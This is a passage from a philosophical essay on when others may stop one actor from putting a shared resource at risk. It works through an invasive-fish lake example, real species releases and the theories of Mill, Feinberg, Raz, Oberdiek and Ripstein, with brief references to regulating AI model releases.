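# When Others May Stop One Actor from Putting a Shared Resource at Risk

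## The question and a test case

Many people can depend on a shared resource that none of them may claim alone, such as a lake, the atmosphere, an orbit or a widely used piece of software. Usually any one of them can put it at risk without asking the rest. A town can stock the lake with a new species of fish, a company can crowd an orbit with satellites, and a developer can release an AI model that is good at finding security holes in the software everyone runs. If the others object and the actor goes ahead anyway, may they stop it? Philosophers, lawyers and economists have worked on this question, mostly separately, and their answers draw on harm, rights, property, consent and the theory of group judgement.

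To override an actor is to stop its conduct, delay it or put conditions on it against the actor's will. Whether others may do so depends on four questions. The first is whether there is a ground, meaning something about the conduct that gives others a reason to interfere. The best-known candidate is the harm principle of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, which allows power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The second is who has standing to act on that ground. A drunk driver gives the police good reason to stop him, but it does not follow that any third party (anyone other than the actor) may run him off the road. The third is which means are justified, since a reason good enough for demanding an explanation may be far too weak for a ban. The fourth is who counts as affected, which determines whose losses count and, on the all-affected principle,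 who should have a say in the decision.

An objection alone does not justify stopping someone from imposing a risk. If imposing a risk required the actual consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident could veto anyone else's driving in her town. People would keep blocking each other, and the result would be what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) calls "a society of stalemates".

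### Ten towns and a fish

Ten towns of 1,000 households each share a lake, and every household gets something from its fishery. Weeds are choking the lake, and one town plans to release a non-native fish that eats them. If the plan works, each household in all ten towns gains 50 units of money. If it fails, the fish destroys the fishery and each household loses 2,000. Once the fish breed, nobody can remove them. The other nine towns object, but the town still intends to release the fish.

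The usual way to weigh such a gamble is by its expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. With p for the chance of failure, the expected value per household is

(1 − p) × 50 − p × 2,000 = 50 − 2,050p

At a 2% chance of failure this gives 49 − 40, a gain of 9 per household, or 90,000 for the lake as a whole. At 3% it gives 48.5 − 60, a loss of 11.5 per household, or 115,000 in all. The gain and loss balance when p is 50/2,050, or about 2.4%. These figures are averages over many imagined releases, but there will be only one release, and each household will either gain 50 or lose 2,000.

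The lake is a harder test than the familiar case of a factory that keeps the profit and sends its waste downstream, because the acting town is not being greedy. Its own households stand to lose as much as anyone's, and it may sincerely believe that it is helping the other nine towns. But if the fishery collapses, people who did not choose the risk bear 18 million of the 20 million lost.

The sum also depends on whom it includes. Suppose villages down the outflowing river have no weeds to clear but would lose 2,000 per household if the fishery collapsed. At a 2% chance of failure, each of those households faces an expected loss of 40 and no offsetting gain, so including 2,250 of them would cancel the ten towns' entire expected gain, even though the biology is unchanged.

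### Risk, pessimism and caution

"Risk" has several meanings, and people in a dispute like this one often switch between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common ones. The risk may be the unwanted event itself (the loss of the fishery) or its cause (the fish). It may be the probability of the event, here 2%, or the probability multiplied by the severity, here 40 per household. This last sense is the standard technical one in many fields, and *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In the fifth sense, used by decision theorists, a decision is made "under risk" when the decision-maker knows the probabilities and "under uncertainty" when they do not.

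Strictly speaking, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty. Engineers can treat a machine part's failure rate as known if the part has a long service record, but the 2% figure for a fish that has never lived in this lake is an expert's guess. Probably no biologist could tell a 2% chance from a 3% chance in such a case, yet that difference determines whether the release is a good bet on average.

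The nine towns may therefore be objecting to different things. A town that puts the chance of failure at 3%, when the best evidence supports 2%, is pessimistic, and better evidence might change its mind. A town that accepts the 2% and still refuses is cautious. More biological evidence will not change its mind, because it would rather forgo a small average gain than take any avoidable chance of losing the fishery. Another town might find the odds acceptable and object only to not being consulted.

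By the rule of expected value, the cautious town is making a mistake, at least if 50 and 2,000 measure what the outcomes are worth to people. If they are sums of money, losing 2,000 may well hurt a poor household far more than forty times as much as gaining 50 helps it, which puts its break-even point below 2.4%. But critics think the rule itself is too strict. Compare a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty die. The second risk carries half the expected deaths, so anyone who values lives equally and follows the rule must prefer it. Plenty of people would still do more to prevent the accident that kills fifty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this preference among the morally reasonable positions that the rule forbids. The risk to the lake is similar, since all 10,000 households lose together or not at all.

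### What cannot be undone

Once released, the fish would be there for good. This seems to strengthen the case for stopping the release, though it is less obvious why. In a sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that an afternoon spent on tennis instead of work never comes back. Likewise, if the nine towns delay the release for a year, that year of clear water is gone for good. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, gives a more useful test. A loss is irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or restore it well enough.

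Economics offers one reason to give such losses extra weight. When a choice can't be undone and more knowledge is coming, it is worth paying something to keep the choice open, and economists call that sum the option value. Suppose a season's study could establish for certain whether the fish would destroy the lake's fishery. Starting from a 2% chance of failure, the towns would release the fish in the 98 cases out of 100 where it is safe and leave the lake alone in the other two. Their expected gain would be 49 per household instead of 9, so the study is worth up to 40 per household, more than four times the expected gain from releasing at once. The true figure is lower, because real studies leave some doubt and the towns would have to live with the weeds for another season. Even so, waiting can be the better choice when releasing at once has a positive expected gain, as long as the knowledge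 is worth more than the towns lose by waiting. This argument depends on the fish being permanent. If the towns could cheaply net them all out again, they could release the fish to find out whether they were safe.

Sunstein's other reason, from environmental ethics, is that some losses differ in kind from anything one might get in exchange. If the lake held a species found nowhere else, a household could accept the figure of 2,000 for its lost catch and still deny that the figure covered the extinction, without thinking the species infinitely valuable. Unlike option value, this idea provides no premium to add to the calculation, and it does not by itself determine what the towns should do.

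### Two real releases

Officials in British East Africa argued for decades over whether to put the Nile perch, a predator that can weigh over 200 kilograms, into Lake Victoria. Researchers opposed it as a precaution, while some fishery managers wanted it for the catch and for sport fishing. The perch turned up in the lake in 1960, though there had been no formal decision to introduce it. *The origins of the Nile perch in Lake Victoria* (Pringle 2005) examines who put the fish there, when and why, which had long been unclear. Records and interviews point to secret releases on the Ugandan shore in 1954. In the mid-1970s several ecologists judged the introduction a success. Over the next ten years the perch multiplied roughly a hundredfold and played a major part in the extinction of some 200 native species of cichlid. It also helped turn a local fishery exporting about $1 million a year into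 one exporting about $260 million.

Michigan's release of Pacific salmon went differently. Eight American states, the province of Ontario and several Native American tribes have authority over parts of the Great Lakes. According to Tanner and Tody's *History of the Great Lakes Salmon Fishery* (2002), Michigan's fisheries staff proposed in 1964 to turn the state's waters over from commercial to sport fishing, and the state's own commission approved. The federal fisheries bureau actively opposed the shift. In spring 1966 the state put more than 800,000 young coho salmon into tributaries of Lakes Michigan and Superior. The next year it shared eggs with four other states and Ontario, and by 1996 the sport fishery on the American side drew 2 million anglers, who spent $1.4 billion. The fishery still exists, according to Michigan DNR's *DNR remembers the legacy of Dr. Howard Tanner* (2026).

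Tanner and Tody ran the programme, so their account is sympathetic, but even they describe gains and losses that were spread unevenly, unlike those in the ten towns. The state all but banned the large-mesh gill nets that commercial fishermen used, and paid the fishermen for their boats and gear.

How the perch and salmon releases turned out doesn't show whether someone should have stopped them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who sends a very heavy load over a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing. The bridge holds, but few people would say that the decision was therefore right. Anyone who wants to stop a release has to decide beforehand, knowing only the chances, so the question is about pure risk, the exposure to a chance of harm considered apart from whether the harm occurs.

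### Whose lake, whose pond

Michigan's officials said they were managing the parts of the Great Lakes inside Michigan's boundaries. But salmon swim across those boundaries, so the question is whether the state was using its own waters or everyone's.

The ten towns can face the same doubt. In the case so far, the acting town puts its fish into a lake that belongs to all of them. Suppose instead that it stocks a pond on its own land, and the pond floods into the lake in wet springs. The chance of failure could still be 2% and the loss 2,000, so the expected value would not change.

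The burden on the objectors changes. An owner does not have to show damage in order to keep others out. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, an American case of 1835 that *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* reprints, a man had walked onto another's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, without marking a tree or cutting a bush. The trial judge found no trespass. The appeal court held that every unauthorised entry is a trespass, and that the extent of the injury affects only the amount of damages. If the towns own the lake jointly, so that no owner may use it without the agreement of all, the nine can likewise refuse the fish without showing damage, even if the risk is 2% or zero. They have no such right over the pond. They must show that the lake is in danger and how badly, so the disagreement over 2% and 3% becomes the whole dispute. The acting town can also now say that it is minding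 its own property.

Common ownership does not always give each owner a veto, however. Each town already fishes the lake without asking the others. International law on shared rivers and lakes does not grant a general veto either. Under *Article 22* of the UN Watercourses Convention, states must take all measures necessary to keep out new species that may damage the ecosystem and so cause significant harm to other states on the watercourse. According to a commentary on the convention, this is not a complete ban on new species. A state that objects under Article 22 therefore has to argue that the species may cause such harm.

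Releasing an AI model looks more like the pond. The developer owns the model, but the software or public safety it might endanger belongs to no one in particular.

### Degrees of override

The nine towns have options other than stopping the fish outright. The table lists the possible overrides from mildest to strongest, with what would be lost under each if the fish were harmless.

| Degree | In the lake case | Cost if the fish is harmless |
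|---|---|---|
| Demand information | The town hands over its trial results and its estimate of failure | Some staff time |
| Impose conditions | Sterile fish only, or a netted-off bay first | A dearer and perhaps less effective release |
| Delay | No release until a season's study is complete | A season of weeds |
| Halt | No release | The full gain of 50 per household |
| Reverse | Remove the fish and restore the fishery | The gain, plus the cost of removal |

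The steps can overlap. A delay that somebody keeps renewing amounts to a halt, and so does a condition that the actor cannot meet. For example, if the nine towns insisted on a deposit covering their possible loss of 18 million, it would come to 18,000 for each household in the acting town.

The EU's AI Act has a similar ladder for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. *Article 91* lets the European Commission request documents and information, but the Commission must state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for misleading answers. *Article 92* lets the Commission access and evaluate the model, and appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 93* goes further and lets it request measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level. The Commission may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw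 or recall the model. The article does not list delay separately. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that users already have.

Recall works only if there is still something to return or switch off. Breeding fish can't be recalled once they are released, so the nine towns have only the four milder degrees, which are useful only before the release.

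## Preventing harm to others: Mill and Feinberg

The nine towns have to act before the release, when nobody has lost anything yet. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill meant the harm principle to govern everything society does to control the individual, whether through legal penalties or the pressure of public opinion. Only preventing harm to others can justify that control, so society may not force people to do something merely for their own good.

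Mill thought the strongest argument for drawing the line there was that a majority is more often right when it judges its own interests than when it interferes with conduct that concerns only the person himself. He expects such interference to be wrong, because the majority mistakes its own tastes for morality. The nine towns are judging their own interests, since they want to go on catching fish. But knowing those interests doesn't help them judge whether the chance of failure is 2% or 3%.

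Mill also saw that people can stretch the idea of harm until it covers anything they dislike. His example was the Alliance, a temperance society whose secretary claimed that the trade in strong drink invaded his "social rights". Mill called this principle monstrous because it would give everyone a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they should. A fisherman who simply hates the idea of a foreign fish in the lake therefore has no claim under the harm principle.

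### Danger before damage

Mill would not punish a man simply for being drunk, but he would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, because the policeman has a duty to others and has put them in danger. Wherever there is "a definite risk of damage" to an individual or to the public, Mill says, the case is a matter of morality or law rather than liberty. He contrasts this with merely "contingent" or "constructive" injuries, where the conduct breaches no specific duty to the public and does no perceptible harm to any particular person except the agent. He thinks society can bear those injuries for the sake of freedom.

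Mill never says how likely damage must be before the risk is definite. The release seems to pose a definite risk, since biologists can explain how the fish would destroy the fishery and the towns could list the households that would lose. The chance that the release would tempt people at other lakes to act recklessly looks more like a constructive injury.

Society may also regulate the sale of goods because, in Mill's words, "trade is a social act" that affects other people's interests. He defended free trade because he thought it produced cheaper and better goods, a ground he kept separate from individual liberty. He therefore treated most restraints on producers as a practical question, and he thought it undeniable that governments may, in principle, act against adulterated goods or make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs. Stocking a lake that 10,000 households fish is a social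 act in the same sense, so the town doing it can't reply that the matter is its own business and has to argue that stopping the release would do more harm than good.

Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if a fall is only possible, others should warn him and then let him decide, unless he is a child or is in no state to think. Mill's reason is that only the man can judge whether his purpose in crossing is worth the risk. That reason holds when the risk is his own. The acting town can judge what clear water is worth to its 1,000 households, but nine-tenths of the possible loss would fall on other people, so the example does not entitle the town to be warned rather than stopped.

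Mill's example of poison sales is closer to the lake case, because the danger falls on others and the product is useful. If people bought poison only to commit murder, Mill says, the state could rightly ban it. Since poison also has honest uses, a ban would hurt innocent buyers too. He would instead require a warning label, because no buyer could want to be unaware that it is poisonous. He would also let the law make the seller record the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quantity and the stated purpose. These records would hardly delay honest buyers but would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection. He rejects requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would always make poison more expensive and sometimes make it impossible to get.

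Mill preferred such light measures partly because he thought governments could abuse the power to prevent crime far more easily than the power to punish it. Almost any freedom, he argued, can fairly be described as making some offence easier. Glod, in *Mill's Applications of the Harm Principle*, adds that stopping people on the remotest chance of harm would probably do more harm than it prevented, because most of what people do is harmless or useful. Still, Mill allowed both officials and private persons to stop someone who was evidently preparing a crime. He would also let the law penalise a man for getting drunk if he had already been convicted of violence while drunk. Glod's modern parallel is drunk driving, which carries a different kind of risk from drinking at home. In all these cases there is specific evidence that the person or act is dangerous, beyond the mere possibility of harm.

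### What harm does and does not justify

The nine towns need to show more than a risk of harm. Mill holds that only damage to others' interests, or the probability of it, can justify interference, but he warns that it does not always do so. The winner of a competitive examination causes the other candidates a real loss, yet society does not interfere unless he has used force, fraud or treachery, because people in general do better when they can compete freely. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* stresses the order of Mill's reasoning. Conduct that damages other people's interests gives society jurisdiction, and only then does it make sense to ask whether interfering would promote the general welfare. Evidence that the fish could destroy the fishery therefore entitles the nine towns to be heard, but they must still show that stopping the use of the fish is worth putting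 up with the weeds.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg worked the principle out in much more detail, mainly for the criminal law. His version is more modest than Mill's because, as Bowen explains, it holds only that preventing harm to others counts in a law's favour, and other reasons may count for or against the law. Feinberg (1984), in *Harm to Others*, defines harm for this purpose as a wrongful setback to a person's interests. A person has an interest in something if she is better or worse off depending on how it fares. A setback is wrongful if it violates her rights without justification or excuse. The losing candidate suffers a setback but is not wronged. In *Dougherty v. Stepp*, the uninvited visitor wronged the landowner but, having cut no bushes, hardly set back the landowner's interests.

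In an earlier article, Feinberg adds that nature and bad luck can defeat an interest, but only people can invade one. If a flood carried wild fish into the lake from a remote river, the households would suffer terribly, but nobody would have harmed them in the legal sense. The same loss can be a harm if a town puts the fish there.

Mill never defined harm, so scholars dispute whether he also built wrongfulness into it. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues that he did not, and that the losing candidates are harmed even though nobody has violated their rights. *The Three (Four) Criteria of Legitimate Coercion in Mill's Moral Theory* distinguishes harm from wrong but requires both before anyone may punish. For the state to punish, the act must also be grave enough that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. At the lake, the definition affects what the nine towns must prove first. If harm means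 any setback, the threat to their catch is enough to raise the question of whether others may intervene. If it means a wrongful setback, they must first show that they have a right to the fishery, which depends partly on who owns the lake.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Interpreters also disagree about whose conduct the principle covers. In 1972, D. G. Brown defended the causation reading, under which society may interfere only with conduct that itself causes harm to others. In 1979, David Lyons defended the prevention reading, under which society may interfere with any conduct if doing so prevents harm to others. Mill says the law may compel people to testify in court and to carry out easy rescues. The prevention reading easily explains these duties. A defender of the causation reading has to say that a silent witness causes harm by doing nothing, but many people would say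 she merely allows it.

Mark Tunick revived the causation reading in 2024, based partly on evidence Mill gave to a royal commission in 1870. Parliament had restricted prostitutes to limit the spread of venereal disease. Mill objected that the laws singled out the women, even though their clients were the ones who infected innocent people. Tunick infers that, for Mill, society may interfere only with the immediate cause of a harm. But as *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* points out, Mill told the commission that if the law imposed examinations at all, it should impose them on men as well as women. That would make no sense if he had thought the women exempt in principle. In an 1868 letter he also wanted tougher action against receivers of stolen goods, since there could be no professional thieves without them.

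This is good evidence against the narrowest causation reading. It does not establish the prevention reading, because Mill could have held that anyone in the chain of events leading to a harm may be interfered with, however far back. Either reading would let the nine towns stop a release that was going to destroy the fishery, but the two differ over bystanders. Suppose the fish are already in a pond, and a landowner who played no part in putting them there refuses to let the towns string a net across her stretch of the stream between the pond and the lake. The towns may have a case for overriding her on the prevention reading, but they have none on the strict causation reading.

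### Non-consensual harm

Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, proposes that the only justification for interfering is to prevent harm to which the person harmed does not consent, whether that person is the agent or someone else. This test replaces Mill's line between conduct that concerns oneself and conduct that concerns others, which critics have long complained is hard to draw because almost everything affects somebody. Mill himself doesn't keep to that line. He lets people seize the man at the bridge, and he refuses to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery, although in both cases the agent is the one who would suffer. He also protects conduct that harms others with their free and undeceived consent. Saunders can explain all three positions. The man at the bridge, for example, has not consented to the risk because he doesn't know about it.

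Saunders, too, limits the reasons for interfering but does not settle when to interfere. The nine towns have refused the fish, so any harm it did them would be non-consensual, which gives them a reason to interfere. They would still have to weigh the harm prevented against the liberty lost.

He then asks about unwanted benefits, a question that matters here because the acting town thinks it is helping everyone. A narrow version of his principle lets society interfere only to prevent non-consensual harm, while a wide version also lets it prevent non-consensual benefits. Suppose the fish were perfectly safe and certain to bring every household 50. The nine towns would then have grounds to stop the acting town only on the wide version. Saunders doesn't choose between the versions, though he finds it puzzling that people should have a say over what harms them but not over what benefits them.

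The wide version seems awkward when applied to the lake. The water clears for everyone or for no one, so a single household that preferred the weeds would have a ground for blocking a gain to the other 9,999. Saunders notices a similar problem with free speech. If hearing an unwelcome opinion is a benefit, one listener's refusal would deprive others who may want to hear it, so he suggests that refusal might count only if everyone refused.

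### When no single act does the damage

Suppose the fishery can survive if at most 6 tonnes of fertiliser wash into the lake each year, and each of the ten towns lets in 1 tonne. The fishery dies, but any one town can truthfully say that the fishery would have died anyway, since the other nine let in 9 tonnes. Kahn (2023) describes harms of this type as foreseeable and caused by humans, although it is unclear what duties each individual has regarding them.

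Feinberg calls these accumulative harms, and pollution is his main example. He thinks the harm principle supports regulating them, but a discharge that would be harmless alone is not obviously wrongful, and people can't tell whose discharge is excessive until somebody has decided how much the lake can take and how to divide that amount. So the legislature has to set a limit and allot shares, considering fairness and the usefulness of each activity. If the ten towns are each allotted 0.6 tonnes, a town that keeps discharging 1 tonne wrongs the others. Until such a rule exists, the others would find it much harder to justify overriding any one town.

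The original case is not accumulative, because one town's fish could ruin the lake on their own. But small risks can accumulate too. If all ten towns stock their own ponds, and each pond has an independent 0.5% chance of letting fish escape and destroy the fishery, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%. A rule that ignored every risk below 1% would allow all ten ponds, even though their combined risk is about twice the break-even level of 2.4%.

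### Whether pure risk is a harm

In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, Husak observes that philosophers of criminal law, led by Feinberg, made nearly all their progress on conduct that causes harm every time someone engages in it. At a 2% chance of failure, the town's release of the fish would do no damage 98 times in 100, which raises the question of whether the town has harmed anyone if the water clears. Bowen remarks that theorising would be easier if risk were itself harmful, since a principle about harm would then apply directly to risky conduct.

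The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that putting someone at risk harms them. On her view, people have an interest in facing a low chance of injury as well as in avoiding injury. Someone who raises that chance sets back this interest and leaves them worse off, whatever happens afterwards. Her view has some plausibility. A lottery ticket is worth money before the draw, and most people who learned that they had breathed in asbestos years ago would think that something bad had already happened to them, even if they never fell ill.

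Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, argued the opposite in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995). His objection depends on what a probability is. If "2%" measures how little people know about the fish, raising it changes what people know and need not make any household worse off. If it measures how often such fish have destroyed fisheries, it describes a whole class of lakes, and this lake may be one the fish was never going to damage. Either way, a household that loses nothing is no worse off than it would have been without the risk. Finkelstein's view also seems to imply that a household that loses its 2,000 has suffered two harms, the loss and the earlier chance of it, and it is not obvious that both should count.

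On Perry's view, the town that clears the weeds has harmed nobody, though it may have behaved recklessly. On Finkelstein's view, it did some harm on the day of the release. But if a chance of loss is a harm, a chance of gain should be a benefit. At a 2% risk, each household in the nine towns received an expected gain of 49 and an expected loss of 40, so they could complain about the risk but hardly about the whole gamble. The villages downriver would have a better complaint, since they stood to gain nothing.

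Mill's principle can justify stopping the release beforehand even if Finkelstein is wrong, because the principle is about preventing harm, and people can set out to prevent a harm that might not have happened. Mill's own wording includes the probability of damage. The causation reading needs a small adjustment, which *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* suggests, to cover types of conduct that tend to cause harm even when a particular instance does none. With that adjustment, Perry can support a law against drunk driving while denying that the driver who gets home safely has harmed anyone.

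The dispute matters more in practice after a gamble has succeeded, when no harm is left to prevent and the question is whether the actor owes anything. David McCarthy has suggested that the law's practices of liability and compensation reflect a basic norm of holding people liable for imposing risk on others. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend this idea against objections by Perry and by Arthur Ripstein, a critic of the harm principle. Under such a norm, the town could owe the river villages something even if the fishery thrived. One can also condemn pure risk without calling it harm, for example as a loss of autonomy or a violation of a right. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, reports that many philosophers accept a right not to be put at risk, but that attempts to say exactly what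 it covers run into notorious puzzles.

### Feinberg's rules at the lake

A legislator who means to prevent harm has to decide how much risk to tolerate. In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg weighs the gravity of the possible harm, its probability and the value of the conduct that threatens it. A graver harm justifies prohibition at a lower probability, while it is reasonable to run more risk for conduct that is more valuable to the actor and to others.

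The harm done by a restriction also matters. Feinberg's *Social Philosophy* discusses the American Civil Liberties Union's argument that censoring obscenity harms both the author and the public, which may lose valuable work along with the filth. The organisation would accept censorship only where there was a "clear and present danger" of a substantial evil, a test Feinberg treats as a corollary of the harm principle. Few people would value clear water as highly as free speech, so the fish deserves less protection, but it deserves some because every household stands to gain from it.

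The rules are clear when the risk is very high or very low. At a 20% chance of failure, each household would lose 360 on average from the release, and no sensible value placed on clear water would justify it. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from failure is only 0.20 per household, against an expected gain of nearly 50, so the nine towns would have a very weak case for stopping the release. A 2% chance is harder to judge. The possible harm is grave and permanent, so even a small probability can justify a ban, but the release is also valuable enough to excuse some risk.

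Feinberg's rules determine whether each factor counts for or against stopping an action, but not how much weight it gets, so two legislators can follow them and reach opposite decisions. One might use expected value, find a gain of 9 per household (49 − 40), and allow the release. Another might count the loss double because it would be irreversible and would affect all 10,000 households at once. She would find a loss of 31 per household (49 − 80), with a break-even point of about 1.2% instead of 2.4%, and stop the release.

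The value of the conduct also depends on the alternatives. If the towns could cut the weeds by machine, at no risk to the fishery and for a net gain of 20 per household, the expected gain of 9 from the fish would excuse very little risk. Since the rules count value to the actor and to others together, they don't settle whether gains in the ten towns can excuse a risk to river villages that gain nothing.

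The milder overrides are easier to justify, because the acting town loses so little from them if the fish is harmless. Even a legislator who went by expected value could demand the town's trial results, and could insist on sterile fish if they cleared the weeds nearly as well. Whether a 2% risk justifies an outright halt depends on how much extra weight a permanent loss deserves, which Feinberg left to the legislator's judgement.

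## Autonomy and rights: Raz, Ripstein, Nozick and Oberdiek

Feinberg's legislator weighs the value of the acting town's conduct against the danger. The town could object that this misses its complaint. People care about running their own affairs as well as about how those affairs turn out, and the nine towns mean to make this decision for it. A fishing household in one of the nine can make almost the same complaint. It has planned its life around the lake, and the acting town is about to put those plans at risk with a fish the household never chose. Both complaints appeal to autonomy, a person's capacity to direct their own life, which requires adequate options and freedom from coercion.

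Autonomy therefore supports both the claim to act and the claim not to be part of someone else's gamble. Deciding between them requires a fuller account of how people lose control of their lives. This might happen when their options shrink, or when others use or endanger what is rightfully theirs.

### Options and coercion

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation. Raz looks mainly at options, and he illustrates the need for them with two examples. A man trapped in a pit has enough to eat but can decide only things like when to sleep or whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a beast that never stops hunting her, so all her decisions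 are about staying alive. Neither is autonomous, even if the beast never catches the woman.

Raz derives a version of the harm principle from this idea in *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986), a chapter of the book. Autonomy matters so much to a good life that people have duties to secure its conditions for one another. Someone who takes away another person's options, or her ability to use them, breaches those duties and harms her. The state may use coercion to prevent such harm, because doing so protects autonomy. But coercion also reduces the autonomy of the people coerced. Using it to stop conduct that harms nobody would reduce their autonomy without protecting anyone else's, so the law may coerce people only to prevent harm.

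This is an unusual way to arrive at the harm principle, because Raz is a perfectionist, someone who thinks governments should help people live good lives. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, points out that some perfectionists reject the principle because they want the state to steer people away from worthless pursuits even when nobody else gets hurt. Raz keeps the principle by allowing the state to steer people without force. The state could fund museums, for example, but not imprison people for never visiting one.

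Raz gives two reasons why coercion needs special justification. First, it overrides the victim's independence and expresses a lack of respect for her. Second, its usual instruments are crude, because a prisoner loses nearly all her options, not only the bad one the law was aimed at. The second reason is weaker in the lake case, because an order against one species of fish, backed by a fine, leaves the town free to do almost everything else. But the order would still overrule the town's own judgement, which is a reason to try sterile fish or a netted-off bay before ordering a halt.

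Raz holds that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, not every option, so a ban on the fish need not deprive the acting town of autonomy. If the fishery collapsed, a household that sells fish for a living might have to move away, while a schoolteacher who fishes at weekends would lose a hobby. Both losses count as 2,000 in the expected-value sum, but on Raz's account the household suffers a much graver harm.

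*The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (2009) stresses that, for Raz, autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of morally upright ends. On this view, the acting town's claim has some weight because clearing weeds is a decent aim, but the town would have no such claim if it stocked the lake out of spite. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this restriction is too strong and that bad options can also matter to the value of autonomy.

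Raz's harm principle may also restrain the state less than it appears to. He counts some failures to give people options as harm, so he can justify coercive taxation to pay for public goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* examines his and Feinberg's defences of the principle, and suggests that principled limits to the law are hard to find. At the lake, almost anything that threatens people's livelihoods could count as harm, so people would mostly argue about how much autonomy each side could lose.

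### Losing a safe choice

The fishing household would lose its livelihood only if the release failed, and the chance of that is 2%. John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that putting people at risk takes away safe options they would otherwise have had, and so reduces their autonomy even if no harm follows. On this view, the household loses some autonomy even if the release succeeds. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. Suppose someone hides a trap in a field that a woman crosses every day. She may never step on it, but she can no longer choose a safe walk across the field.

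Before the release, a household could buy a new boat and count on there being fish to catch. Afterwards, it must either buy the boat and risk having no fish to catch, or keep its money and give up the plan. The household suffers this loss as soon as the release happens, so it can complain without first deciding whether pure risk is a harm in the ordinary sense.

Oberdiek holds that autonomy depends on the options a person really has, whatever she believes about them. This answers the objection that a risk nobody notices narrows nothing. If the town releases the fish secretly at night, the household buys the boat just as it would have done, and if the fish turn out to be harmless, nobody's plans have changed. On Oberdiek's view, the risk still narrowed the household's options. An old example of John Locke's makes the same point. Somebody carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door,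 and the man wakes up, likes the company and stays willingly, although he was never free to leave. Secrecy arguably makes the household's position worse, because a family that knew about the fish could at least put off buying the boat.

The reply works well for traps and locked doors, which are really there, but it is less clear that it works for a 2% risk. Perry's objection applies here too, because if the fish was never going to damage this lake, the field had no trap in it. Oberdiek can answer that risk depends on the available evidence, so an option is safe only if people have good reason to think it is. On that reading, the household has lost something it could rely on, which is a real loss to anyone making plans, though a smaller one than losing the fishery.

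Almost everything people do takes away somebody's perfectly safe option. A neighbour who starts driving to work, for example, makes the street slightly more dangerous to cross. Oberdiek concludes that people who impose risks need a justification, not that all risks are wrong. The acting town can offer the other towns a justification, since clear water would give all ten towns new options, but it has no comparable justification to offer the villages downriver.

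### The harmless trespass

Some wrongs leave the victim's options unchanged. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines letting himself into someone's house and napping in the owner's bed while the owner is out. He doesn't damage the lock, he brings his own sheets and he wears a hairnet. The owner never finds out and is no worse off. Most people would still say that he had wronged the owner and that the law may forbid such visits, but the harm principle, narrowly construed, can't explain why.

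If a society allowed these visits, everyone would be nervous about their homes because they already think that strangers should not be in their beds. So the reply that a ban prevents harm by preventing this nervousness seems to get the explanation backwards.

Ripstein takes his alternative from Mill, who wrote that the individual is sovereign over his own body and mind. Under this "sovereignty principle", each person may use her body and property for her own purposes, as long as everyone else has the same independence. The state may restrict people only to protect that equal independence. Someone can violate your independence by damaging what is yours or by using it without your permission, as the man with the hairnet does.

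Equal independence does not guarantee anyone favourable surroundings. If a better bakery opens across the road and takes all your customers, your bakery may close, but nobody has used or damaged anything that belongs to you. Ownership of the lake is therefore decisive. As joint owners, the nine towns could object even to a perfectly safe fish, just as the homeowner can object to a harmless nap. If nobody owns the lake and the households have no right to the fish in it, the collapse of the fishery looks more like the bakery's loss of customers. Raz would count the loss of a livelihood as a harm in either case. His view seems better suited to a resource that many people depend on and none of them owns, but it also justifies interference in a much wider range of cases.

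Ripstein's approach is more helpful on who decides how much risk is acceptable. In an earlier book, *Equality, Responsibility, and the Law* (1999), he defends the law's requirement of reasonable care, which is the same for everyone, because the alternatives would let one party set the terms for all. If people had to be only as careful as they themselves thought necessary, other people's safety would depend on their opinions. Requiring as much care as the most anxious person nearby demanded would instead make everyone else's freedom depend on that person's opinions.

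Equal independence requires a standard that would bind any of the ten towns in the same position. The acting town may sincerely put the chance of failure at 2%, but that does not give it the right to decide how much risk everyone on the lake should bear. The most frightened of the other nine towns has no such right either, and the nine towns' greater numbers do not make their estimate a fair rule.

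### Why paying for the damage may not be enough

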